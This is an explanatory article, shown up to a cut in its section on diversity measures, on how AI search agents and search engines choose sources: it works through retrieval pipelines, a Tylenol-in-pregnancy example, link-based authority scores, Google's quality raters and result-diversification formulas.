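# How AI Search Agents Choose Sources, and What That Does to the Truth of Their Answers

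## How does an AI search agent get from a question to a cited answer?

An AI search agent is a language model that decides when to search, writes its own queries, reads the results and composes an answer, usually with links to its sources. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all do this for some questions. Before the user sees an answer, the agent and its search engine choose which documents to search for, return, open, rely on and cite. Together, these choices are called source selection. An agent reads only a tiny part of the web, so whether its answer is true depends heavily on source selection.

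*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the underlying technique its name. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a language model receives retrieved documents along with the question, so it doesn't have to answer only from what it learned in training. The retriever scores documents against a query and returns the best matches. The candidate pool is the set of documents from which the system chooses what to read or pass to the model.

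A pipeline that Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, built to study disagreement between sources shows how these parts fit together. For most of their queries they took the top ten Google results as the pool. They cut each page into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A retrieval model then turned the query and every passage into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scored each passage by the dot product of the two:

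score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

The best-scoring text from each page became the evidence. The score measures how closely a passage matches the query, not whether the passage is true. When the query is about a false claim, a page that asserts the claim can score as high as one that refutes it.

*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) recounts that early RAG systems ran one or a few queries and passed the results to the model to summarize. In a search agent, the model itself reads the results, decides whether to search again, and stops when it judges that it has enough information. This lets it correct a bad first search but also gives it more chances to make mistakes.

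### One health question, from prompt to citation

A pregnant woman might ask an AI search agent whether taking Tylenol (acetaminophen, also called paracetamol) during pregnancy causes autism in the child. At a press conference in September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women not to take it. *Does Tylenol Use during Pregnancy Cause Autism?*, which Scientific American published in response, called the evidence thin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to change the drug's safety label but told physicians that "a causal relationship hasn't been established", according to The Bump, a parenting site. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the American professional bodies for obstetricians and pediatricians hold that no study has found a causal link, as Live Science reported. An agent researching the question will therefore find conflicting official statements.

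An AI search agent first decides whether to search at all. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that doesn't search answers from its parametric knowledge, which is what it retained from training. On whether acetaminophen in pregnancy is linked to autism, such an answer goes out of date quickly. A model trained in early 2026 would lack the sibling study that Cunningham (2026) reported that June in *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*. But searching can also bring in pages that are worse than the model's parametric knowledge.

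Next, the agent turns the prompt into queries. Amani and colleagues found that agents compress long prompts into short queries, nearly all under about fifteen words, and borrow terms from earlier in the conversation. American news stories mostly use "Tylenol" or "acetaminophen", while many medical journals use "paracetamol", so a search for one name may miss work published under another. If the user wrote "I heard Tylenol causes autism" and the agent includes that phrase in its query, the results will lean toward pages that focus on that claim.

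The search engine then returns an average of five to fourteen links per query, depending on the platform, in Amani and colleagues' data. Anything outside this pool can reach the answer only through the model's memory. The pool may lack the best study, and it may seem to contain more evidence, or newer evidence, than it does. *Study Reveals No Link Between Prenatal Acetaminophen and Autism or ADHD* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) was published by another outlet ten days after Cunningham's article. The two articles appear to cover the same study, so an agent that counted pages would count it twice. *Using acetaminophen during pregnancy may increase children's autism and ADHD risk* (Recovering_Democrat, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, copies part of a Harvard press release from August 2025. The heading gives the original month, but an agent that sorted pages by posting date would treat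 the claim as thirteen months newer than it is.

A search usually returns a title, a link and a short extract for each result, and the agent chooses which pages to open. The documentation for OpenAI's *Web search* tool lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, so a model can stop after the search and answer from extracts. Cattan and colleagues found that Google's extracts often omit the context a reader needs to make sense of a disagreement. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts gave several years, including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events in the company's history. Even an agent that finds the right page may see only its beginning. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of research agents, supplies five documents per search and cuts each to its first 512 tokens to save money.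 After the cut, at least one relevant document still contains the answer for 86.5% of the questions.

The forum's extract from the Harvard release shows what a reader can miss by seeing only part of a source. It names Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health, and then ends. CSPI, an American consumer group, adds that Baccarelli had earlier received $150,000 to testify for families suing the maker of Tylenol, in a case that failed in 2024 for lack of scientific evidence. A careful reader would want to know about the payment before relying on that one review, though it does not make the research wrong.

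By now the agent has pages that contradict each other and must decide which to believe. Some developers give it a rule for this. The prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs the model to prefer and cite first government and university sites, international bodies such as the WHO, peer-reviewed journals and major news outlets, and to rank blogs and forums low. With that rule, the agent would discount the forum post, but it still could not choose between the FDA, the WHO and Harvard's press office, because all three are in the preferred group.

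So the agent must weigh the evidence itself, and irrelevant features, such as the order of the documents, can change the result. *HealthContradict* (2025) supplies 920 pairs of web pages on 81 health questions with known answers. In each pair, one page agrees with the scientific evidence and the other contradicts it. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) uses these pairs to test whether swapping the order of the two pages changes a model's answer or its confidence. An agent can also fail by not weighing the evidence at all and reporting that "studies disagree" when the better studies agree.

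Last, the agent writes its answer and attaches citations. Citation support refers to whether a cited page backs the statement linked to it. A link may point to a page that does not contain the claim, or the claim may come from a page the agent read but did not cite. In Amani and colleagues' data, uncited results supported between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the platform and setting. Other claims come from the model's memory but appear among linked sentences as though they had the same backing.

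An assistant can also handle this question well. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) described a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT-5 about acetaminophen in pregnancy, including autism and dosage, and compared its replies with the guidelines of two American medical societies. The replies matched the guidelines more closely than the researchers had expected. The test measured agreement with the guidelines, which is a good measure of accuracy only where the guidelines are sound.

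### What makes an answer truthful

A truthful answer makes correct claims, expresses confidence that fits the evidence, and omits nothing whose absence would mislead the reader. AI companies have adopted similar standards for their models. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, a model is "lying by omission" if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks for confidence in line with evidence and sound reasoning, even where official bodies disagree, and includes "selective emphasis" and "technically true statements" among the means of deception.

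For source selection, it makes more sense to judge the answer than what the model is trying to do, which is what both documents mainly address. An omission misleads the reader just as much whether the agent never opened the page or read it and left the information out.

Suppose an agent answers the Tylenol question with a single sentence and a link to the study it cites: in a study of nearly 2.5 million Swedish children, 1.42% of those exposed to the drug before birth had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* confirms the figures, and the cited study supports the sentence. Most readers would conclude that the drug slightly raises the risk of autism.

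But the same study also compared siblings born to the same mother, who share much of their genetic inheritance and home life. Among siblings the association disappeared. The hazard ratio for autism was very close to 1, meaning that exposed and unexposed children were diagnosed at nearly the same rate. The gap in the wider population therefore probably reflects differences between families. The one-sentence answer left out the sibling comparison. It also left out an expert consensus, reported in *Research doesn't show using Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism* (Czopek, 2025), that untreated fever can endanger both mother and child.

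The agent would also mislead readers if it wrote that the Swedish study proves the drug harmless. A second review, *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences*, explains why some researchers doubt that conclusion. The Swedish records show use in about 7.5% of pregnancies, while other studies find about 50%. If many mothers in the "unexposed" group took the drug, the comparison would understate any real difference. Comparing siblings could also hide part of a true effect if the drug acted through biological pathways that siblings share. But midwives collected the data during pregnancy, which reduces the risk of faulty memory, and the sibling analysis had more than 31,000 participants. The study is good evidence against a causal effect, but it isn't proof, so the answer would be overconfident even though it cited a real and relevant study.

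### Three kinds of contested question

A contested question is one on which published sources disagree. They disagree for different reasons, and an answer that suits one kind of dispute can be bad for another.

The evidence has settled some questions that part of the public still disputes. OpenAI's example is whether the Earth is flat. A more consequential one is whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A good answer states the finding plainly, explains the evidence for it, and mentions the dispute without treating it as a reason for doubt. Giving both positions equal space would be false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favors one. The Model Spec instead calls for giving each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

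On other questions, experts disagree. Cattan and colleagues give the example of fasting for people with diabetes. A few small studies report weight loss and a lower need for insulin, while other sources advise diabetics against it. A good answer sets out the main positions, the studies behind each and how strong those studies are, and says what remains unknown. It should also weigh the positions, not just list them. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a benchmark of 3,602 medical questions with about four research abstracts each, distinguishes apparent conflict, substantive conflict and insufficient evidence, partly to catch models that default to "passive equivocation". Even specialists can disagree about which category applies; two reviewers who checked the proposed categories agreed with each other about 88% of the time.

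Other disputes are over values, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. More studies will not resolve these disputes, but they can often answer factual questions within them. A good answer gets those facts right, presents the strongest case for each significant position, and leaves the verdict to the reader. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights. Under this exception, a model asked whether slavery should be legal should answer that slavery is wrong.

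Research on conflicting sources sometimes groups expert disputes with value disputes. Cattan and colleagues put "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" in the same category as "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", and they expect a neutral summary of the viewpoints for both. A neutral summary suits the question about human nature, but for the paracetamol question this standard would reward a model that listed the trials without weighing them. They do expect models to disregard inaccurate sources in their misinformation category, but it contains only 5 of their 458 queries, so the benchmark barely tests how models handle settled findings under public attack.

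A single prompt can also contain more than one kind of dispute, as the Tylenol question does. No one has shown that the drug causes autism. Whether frequent or prolonged use carries some small risk has been closer to a real expert dispute. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* notes that several kinds of study report small to moderate associations with such use, but that many are weakened by patchy recall and unmeasured factors such as infection and smoking. The case for a risk has since weakened. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which the apparent risk shrank once lower-quality studies were excluded. How much unproven risk to accept for pain relief depends partly on the woman's own values. A good answer would tell her plainly that no one has shown that the drug causes autism, explain the remaining doubt and why it has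 narrowed, warn her about untreated fever, and leave the final decision to her and her doctor.

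## How do search engines decide which sources have authority?

A search agent that looks up acetaminophen and autism chooses among pages that a search engine has already ranked. A page can match the query closely and still be unreliable, so search engines also estimate authority, a source's standing based on links, popularity or quality ratings. Authority isn't the same as accuracy, so relying on a search engine makes sense only if authoritative sources are usually accurate.

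### PageRank

The best-known measure of authority is PageRank, which Google has used since its launch. Earlier search engines relied heavily on matching keywords, and some advertisers had learned to mislead them. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), treated links between pages as something like academic citations. In their method a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and for less if that page links to many others:

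PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page j that links to page i, and L(j) is the number of links going out of page j. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. Brin and Page explained the score by imagining a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps the other 15%. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. (Brin and Page printed the first term as 1 − d, yet wrote that the scores add up to one, which requires dividing by N. The order of the pages is the same either way.)

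Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The first term is 0.15/3 = 0.05, so:

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2

PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

Each score depends on the others, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. If each page starts at one third, the first round gives 0.333 for A, 0.192 for B and 0.475 for C. The final scores are 0.388, 0.215 and 0.397. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as high because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A. B's link comes from A, which splits its influence between two pages.

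PageRank does not use the text of the pages. If B held the best study of a question and C held a rumor about it, C would still rank first. Brin and Page described PageRank as a measure of "citation importance" that matches people's sense of what is important, which is a weaker claim than saying it finds the truth.

### Hubs, authorities and trusted seeds

At about the same time, Kleinberg, in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, proposed giving each page two scores. A good authority is a page that many good hubs link to, and a good hub is a page that links to many good authorities. On the Tylenol question, the obstetricians' association might be an authority and a medical library's list of links on drugs in pregnancy might be a hub. Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics set out the two calculations, which feed into each other:

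authority(i) ∝ the sum of hub(j) over pages j that link to i

hub(i) ∝ the sum of authority(k) over pages k that i links to

If every hub score in the three-page web starts at 1, the first authority scores are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, which give new hub scores of 3, 2 and 1. After more rounds, C remains the top authority and A the top hub, while A's authority score shrinks toward zero. PageRank scored A almost as high as C. Kleinberg's method also works on pages gathered for one broad topic, so links from football fans shouldn't do much for a site's authority in medicine.

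Anyone can make links, which is an obvious weakness of both methods. Suppose the owner of page B sets up ten new pages that link only to B. Nobody links to the new pages, but each gets the small score that every page receives and passes most of it to B, so B's PageRank rises and A's and C's fall.

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) tried to fix this by adding human judgment. Experts inspect a small set of pages, and the ones that pass become seeds. The algorithm then runs PageRank but gives a starting score only to the seeds.

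TR(i) = (1 − d) × s(i) + d × Σ TR(j)/L(j)

The seeds share a total of 1 equally, as s(i), and every other page has an s(i) of zero. If A is the only seed and d stays at 0.85, the ten new pages have no trust to pass on, so they can't help B:

| Page | PageRank | PageRank after ten new pages link to B | TrustRank, with or without the new pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.303 | 0.452 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.238 | 0.192 |
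| C | 0.397 | 0.343 | 0.356 |

TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledged that spammers can get around this by posting links on unmoderated message boards, and that some build a "honey pot", a set of useful pages that attracts honest links and secretly passes the benefit to spam. The more links it takes to reach a page from a seed, the more likely it is that one of them is such a link, so the method reduces trust with distance. Gyöngyi's team reported that in a test on 31 million sites, fewer than 200 seed sites were enough to filter spam from a significant fraction of the web.

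But the experts judged only whether a page was spam, so a page that sincerely warned of a nonexistent drug risk would have passed. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) pointed out that the original method's seeds may not cover every topic that has good pages, so an accurate site in a neglected field could get little trust because no seed is near it.

### What Google does with these ideas now

Google still lists PageRank among its core ranking systems but says the method has changed a lot. In the U.S. Department of Justice's notes from the antitrust case against the company, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim described PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source", which feeds into a broader quality score. That description sounds closer to TrustRank than to the 1998 PageRank formula.

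Kim, who started Google's page-quality team, said it was a response to content farms, businesses that paid students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic. Kim also said that the quality score is largely fixed and depends more on the site than on the query, although Google sometimes adjusts it for a particular search. A site can therefore keep much of its score when it publishes on a new subject.

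Google also uses popularity as a separate signal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) cited exhibits suggesting that this signal uses visits recorded by Chrome and the number of links between pages. Another exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice describes Navboost, which measures how often users click on a page for a given query, using the latest 13 months of data. These are a few of more than 100 raw signals, and outsiders don't know how they are weighted. A page's position in Google therefore doesn't reflect PageRank alone, or any other single measure of authority.

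### How human raters judge quality

Google also pays people to judge its results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there are about 16,000 of these raters, all employed through outside contractors. They use a 182-page manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), to rate each page's quality from Lowest to Highest. They separately rate how well a result meets the searcher's needs.

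Much of the quality rating depends on what Google calls E-E-A-T. Experience is the extent to which the creator has the first-hand or life experience the topic needs, such as having used the product under review. Expertise is the extent to which the creator has the necessary knowledge or skill, as an electrician does when giving advice on rewiring. Authoritativeness is how well known the creator or website is as a go-to source for the topic, as the official government page is for passport renewal. Trust is how accurate, honest, safe and reliable the page is. Google puts trust at the center, and the other three only support a rater's assessment of it, so a scammer still gets a low rating even if they are experienced and widely recognized.

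Google applies higher standards to "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which include health, financial security and civic information. For pregnancy, it accepts tips on comfortable sleeping positions from people who have struggled to sleep in the last trimester, but expects advice on which sleep medications are safe to come from experts. The Tylenol question is also about medication safety, so it calls for experts too. On "Your Money or Your Life" topics, Google asks raters to check whether the content is accurate and agrees with "well-established expert consensus".

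Checking pages against expert consensus is a sensible standard for raters who aren't doctors, and Google doesn't require them to be. It asks that they have experience using the web as ordinary people, and tells them to spend a few minutes on a page's main content. Such a rater could notice that a page contradicts the WHO, but probably not that a study failed to compare siblings. This check will usually catch false pages on settled questions. If experts disagree, there may be no consensus to check against, and if the consensus is wrong, the rater will mark down a page that correctly disputes it.

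Google has repeatedly said that these ratings don't directly affect how a page appears in search. It uses them to test changes to its ranking systems, for instance by showing raters the results with and without a proposed change. According to Rijo, Google ran 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023. Google also combines ratings into an overall score for its results, from 0 to 100. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, estimated in court that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower that score by about half a point.

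Raters' scores can still affect rankings indirectly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia named them as one of the two main sources of data for RankEmbed, a model that helps rank pages; the other is search logs. Kim likewise listed raters' labels among the data engineers use to fit most ranking signals. So a rater who gives a health page a low score won't demote that page, but thousands of such scores can change how Google ranks pages that no rater has seen.

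### Does authority predict accuracy?

There is a reasonable case for an agent to favor sources with authority. A good reputation takes years to earn, and an institution that publishes false medical advice risks losing it. People who know a subject are more likely to link to work they think is sound, and may stop if they find serious errors. An agent can't repeat a study of 2.5 million children, so it has to rely on other people's judgment. On acetaminophen and autism, favoring the WHO and the medical societies over anonymous posts would have led it to the better-supported answer.

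This argument holds only if the people who create links can recognize errors and their links reflect what they find. Often neither is true. People link to a page because it's funny, convenient or already at the top of the results. In the 1998 formula, a link from an article debunking a page's claims raises that page's score just as much as a link from an article endorsing them. Old links also tend to stay in place after the evidence has changed. A page from 2015 has had years to collect links, whereas the sibling study reported in June 2026 started with none. Google has freshness systems that favor newer pages for some queries, but newer pages aren't always better.

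Link-buying is a more deliberate problem. In 2012 Google announced Penguin, a system to combat link spam, and later made it part of its core ranking. Other methods exploit a reputation somebody else earned. Google warns its raters about expired domain abuse, in which a new owner buys a lapsed web address and fills it with low-value pages. It also warns them about site reputation abuse, in which outside material appears on an established site to benefit from that site's standing.

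An honestly earned reputation can also mislead when applied to the wrong subject. Google tells raters to research a source's reputation for the topic of the page, because a favorite site for humorous videos may be a poor source of financial information. It also warns that harmful pages can look official or expert, and tells raters to check government and university pages for harm too. A ranking system that relies on site-wide scores can't fully make these distinctions between topics and pages.

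Direct tests of how well link scores predict accuracy have had mixed results. In *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, Griffiths and Christensen (2005) compared the PageRank of depression websites with how well their content matched evidence-based treatment guidelines. They found a moderate positive correlation and concluded that PageRank had some promise as an automatic indicator of quality.

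*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong et al., 2015), a much larger and less encouraging test, reported almost no relationship between a website's PageRank and its estimated accuracy. The team, at Google, extracted factual statements from websites and estimated each site's accuracy, partly from how far its statements agreed with those of other sources. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy. A model produced these accuracy scores, so the study didn't compare PageRank with the sites' true accuracy.

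The two results may be compatible. On a single medical topic, many of the links probably come from hospitals, libraries and other organizations that care whether a page is right. Across the whole web, a link is just as likely to mean that somebody found the page entertaining. One small study of depression sites can't establish this explanation, but if it's correct, authority is most useful for comparing sources within a field whose members check one another's work, and much less useful for comparing a gossip site with a specialist's page.

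### What Tranco and media ratings measure

Researchers who study AI search can't see Google's internal scores, so they often use public substitutes. One is Tranco, a ranking of web domains that Le Pochat and colleagues introduced in 2019 for internet security research. It averages several lists of popular domains over 30 days, which makes it harder to manipulate with a short burst of fake traffic. The lists use different data, such as browser visits, requests to look up a domain's address, and links from other sites. Some of that activity is automated, so a domain can rank highly even if few people read its pages.

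Tranco measures popularity, so it can show whether an AI system favors well-known domains, but not whether those domains are accurate. Google tells its raters to ignore traffic statistics when they judge a site's reputation.

Media-rating databases come closer to measuring accuracy because people examine what each site publishes. NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to assess news sites, scores each site out of 100 on nine criteria. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content, and up to 25 for transparency, such as disclosing who owns it and labeling advertisements. A high score therefore reflects good editorial practice as well as a record of avoiding falsehoods. Media Bias/Fact Check, another widely used database, rates political bias separately from factual reporting. A study that uses only the bias rating can show which way an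 agent's sources lean politically, but not how often they are wrong. Both databases concentrate on news and opinion sites, so they are of little use for assessing the journal articles that matter most for a medical question.

These scores usually apply to a whole site. The forum post that copied part of Harvard's press release would get Free Republic's score, and the original would get Harvard's, even though the copied sentences are identical.

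## How do search engines diversify their results?

A page's relevance and authority scores don't depend on what else is in the results. If one news report on the Swedish acetaminophen study ranks high, other outlets' reports on it will probably rank high too, and an agent that opens five of them may learn little more than it would from one. To avoid this, a search engine can diversify its results by choosing documents partly because they differ from the ones it has already chosen.

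Ranking each page separately follows the probability ranking principle, which lists pages in order of how likely each one is to be relevant. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2015), in *Search Result Diversification*, explain that this guarantees the best list only if the search engine knows those probabilities with certainty and the relevance of one page doesn't depend on the others.

Ambiguous queries break the first assumption. Someone who searches for "bond" may want a type of debt, a string quartet or James Bond. If 60% of searchers want James Bond, pages about him could fill the first screen and leave the other 40% with nothing. Studies suggest that about 16% of queries are ambiguous, and many more leave it unclear which part of a topic the user wants. Repetition breaks the second assumption, because a reader who has found a fact gains little from finding it again. An agent can avoid much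 of the ambiguity by writing a more specific query, such as "bond yields 2026", but the results may still repeat one another.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a simple way to reduce repetition. Their method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), builds the list one page at a time. The most relevant page goes first. For each later place, the system takes every remaining page's relevance and subtracts a penalty for its similarity to whichever listed page it most resembles:

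MMR(d) = λ × relevance(d) − (1 − λ) × highest similarity between d and any page on the list

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. At 1, the system ranks by relevance alone. At 0, it considers only how much the pages differ.

Suppose page A is a news report on the Swedish study, B is another outlet's report on the same study, and C is about the dangers of untreated fever in pregnancy. A has a relevance of 0.90 and goes first. The system then compares B and C:

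| Page | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score with λ = 0.7 | Score with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.331 | 0.697 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.520 |

With a weight of 0.7 on relevance, B scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331 and C wins narrowly. At 0.9, B wins easily. The choice switches from C to B at about 0.73, so a small change to a setting that most users never see can determine whether the agent reads about fever.

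Carbonell and Goldstein recommended starting with a λ of about 0.3 to get an overview of a topic, then rewriting the query and raising λ to about 0.7 to focus on the most important parts. When they tested MMR with five undergraduates, four chose it over ordinary ranking for a search task. This very small study measured which method the students preferred, not whether it led them to correct answers.

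A more serious problem is that MMR can't distinguish a page that supplies missing evidence from one that is off the point. Suppose page D explains how much Tylenol to give a toddler, and has the same relevance as C (0.60) and the same similarity to A (0.20). MMR gives C and D the same score, even though only C contains something a pregnant woman needs to know.

*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two articles. One question needed the articles "1925 Birthday Honours", a list of British awards, and "George V". Ranking by similarity to the query found the 1925 list, then the lists for 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. MMR with a λ of 0.5 kept the 1925 list and replaced the other four with articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath, which removed the repetition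 but still missed "George V". Brouillette's team chose this example to illustrate their own method, which did find "George V", so the example shows how MMR can fail but not how often.

This weakness matters more because MMR is easy to use. According to Brouillette and colleagues, LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, let developers turn it on with a single setting but give no guidance on when to do so.

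### Determinantal point processes

MMR penalizes a page only for its similarity to one other page. A determinantal point process takes account of all the similarities within a set. It is a probability model in which similar items seldom appear together. In the version that Brouillette and colleagues tested, the system fills a table with one number for every pair of pages, multiplying the two pages' relevance scores by their similarity. The probability of choosing a set of pages is proportional to the determinant of that set's part of the table. For two pages with relevance scores s₁ and s₂ and similarity c, the determinant is:

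s₁² × s₂² × (1 − c²)

For A and B this gives 0.90² × 0.88² × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.061. For A and C it gives 0.280, so the model is more than four times as likely to choose A and C. Geometrically, each page is an arrow whose length is its relevance and whose direction represents its content. The determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram formed by two arrows, or of the volume formed by several. Two long arrows that point almost the same way form a parallelogram with little area, so two relevant pages with similar content have a small determinant.

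The penalty for similarity can be severe. If C's relevance fell to 0.30, A and C would still score 0.070, ahead of A and B. Brouillette and colleagues also point out that, unlike MMR, this method has no setting that returns the ordinary relevance ranking. Because it uses the same relevance and similarity scores, it can't distinguish C from D either.

### Covering the parts of a question

Another approach is to list what users might want to know and then look for pages that cover the items on the list. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, used the query "Flash", which could refer to Adobe's media player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a village in England. Their method, IA-Select, needs an estimate of the share of users who want each category, P(c|q), and of the chance that a given page satisfies those users, V(d|q, c). It then tries to maximize the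 probability that an average user finds at least one useful page in the chosen set S:

P(S|q) = Σ P(c|q) × [1 − Π (1 − V(d|q, c))]

The product, Π, is the chance that no page in the set satisfies a user who wants category c. The sum adds the chances of success over all categories.

In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, 70% of users want the first category and 30% want the second. The best page for the first category satisfies half of the people who want it, or 35% of all users, so it ranks first. That leaves another 35% who want the first category but haven't found what they need. The next-best page for that category would satisfy a fifth of them, or 7% of all users. A page from the second category would satisfy a third of its group, or about 10% of all users, so it ranks second. If the search engine had scored each page separately, the next-best page for the first category would have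 ranked second, because on its own it satisfies 14% of all users.

Like MMR, IA-Select picks one page at a time. Checking every possible set would take too long, since there are more than 75 million ways to choose five pages from a hundred. But picking one page at a time doesn't always find the best set. Suppose users split evenly between two categories. One page satisfies 80% of users in each category, while two other pages each satisfy everyone in one category and nobody in the other. If IA-Select has to choose two pages, it picks the general page first and then one of the specialized pages, which together satisfy 90% of users. The two specialized pages would have satisfied everyone. Agrawal and colleagues show that IA-Select's set always scores at least about 63% as high as the best possible set.

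Somebody who wants to download Flash needs only one useful page, but an agent judging whether a drug causes autism might need several studies of the same subtopic. Santos and colleagues similarly note in their survey that controversial queries may require more than one relevant document.

Another method, xQuAD, represents the parts of a question as sub-queries. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, gave this formula for scoring a page d:

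(1 − λ) × P(d|q) + λ × Σ [P(qᵢ|q) × P(d|qᵢ) × Π (1 − P(dⱼ|qᵢ))]

P(d|q) is the page's relevance to the original query. Inside the sum, P(qᵢ|q) is the importance of a sub-query and P(d|qᵢ) is how well the page answers it. The product is the chance that no page on the list has answered that sub-query yet. In xQuAD a higher λ gives more weight to diversity, while in MMR it gives more weight to relevance.

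Suppose the Tylenol question has two equally important sub-queries, one about autism and one about untreated fever. A scores 0.90 on autism and B scores 0.88. C scores 0.80 on fever, and D, the page about toddlers, scores zero on both. If A is already on the list and λ is 0.5, then C gets 0.500, B gets 0.462 and D gets 0.300. C therefore joins the list next and D ranks last, an order that MMR could not have guaranteed.

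This works only because the sub-queries included fever. The 2010 paper took its sub-queries from the related searches and suggestions of three major search engines, which tend to reflect what people already ask. Few people who worry about Tylenol know to ask whether researchers compared siblings. If no sub-query mentions sibling comparisons, xQuAD gives a page no diversity credit for covering them. An agent can write its own sub-queries, but it can also leave out sibling comparisons.

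A third method, PM-2, is modeled on elections. Dang and Croft introduced it in 2012, and Santos and colleagues describe it in their survey. PM-2 treats subtopics as parties, their popularity with users as votes, and places in the results as seats. Before filling each place, the system divides each subtopic's votes by a number that grows with the seats it already holds. The subtopic with the highest score gets the most weight in choosing the next page, but pages also get some credit for covering other subtopics. If 70% of users want one subtopic and 30% want another, a list of ten pages will contain about seven on the first and three on the second.

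Agrawal and colleagues had already argued against proportional allocation. If 60% of people who search for "Flash" mean the software, a proportional list would give it six of the ten results, even though the official Adobe page might satisfy nearly all of those people. Proportional allocation is also a problem on medical questions because popularity measures interest, not importance. If more people search for lawsuits over Tylenol than for the dangers of fever, the lawsuits will get more results.

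### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure is subtopic recall, the share of a question's subtopics that the chosen pages cover. If the Tylenol question has two subtopics, autism and fever, then pages A and B together score 50%, and A and C score 100%. Page order and repetition don't affect the score.

Alpha-nDCG, written α-nDCG, takes both into account. A page earns a point for each subtopic it covers, but each earlier page on that subtopic multiplies the point by 1 − α. Points also count for less further down the list:

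α-DCG = Σ over pages i, Σ over the subtopics that page i covers, (1 − α)ⁿ / log₂(i + 1)

Here i is the page's position and n is the number of earlier pages that cover the subtopic. Dividing a ranking's score by the best achievable score gives its α-nDCG. With α at 0.5, the order A, C, B scores 1 + 0.631 + 0.25 = 1.881, which is the best possible for these three pages. The order A, B, C scores 1.815, so its α-nDCG is 0.965. Both orders have a subtopic recall of 100%.

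With the usual α of 0.5, a page that repeats two subtopics earns half a point for each, as much as a page in the same position that covers one new subtopic. *A comprehensive analysis of parameter settings for novelty-biased cumulative gain* found that this setting can reward systems that keep covering the same few subtopics and penalize too heavily those that cover many.

Both measures need a list of subtopics. Much of the research has used lists from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which organizes shared tests of search systems. *IntenT5* (2021) reports that TREC's web tests from 2009 to 2014 contain 300 queries and 1,090 subtopics. For "obama family tree", one subtopic is a photo essay in TIME magazine and another is where Barack Obama's parents and grandparents came from. From 2009 to 2012, TREC based the subtopics on records of what people searched for and clicked. A list of results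 can therefore score well by covering what users commonly want, even if it leaves out evidence that would change the answer.

The Vendi score doesn't need subtopics, only the similarities between pages. It estimates the effective number of distinct documents in a set, from 1 if all are identical to the full number if they have nothing in common. To calculate it, a computer divides the table of similarities by the number of pages, finds the table's eigenvalues μᵢ (numbers that summarize how its content is spread out), and combines them:

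Vendi score = exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ)

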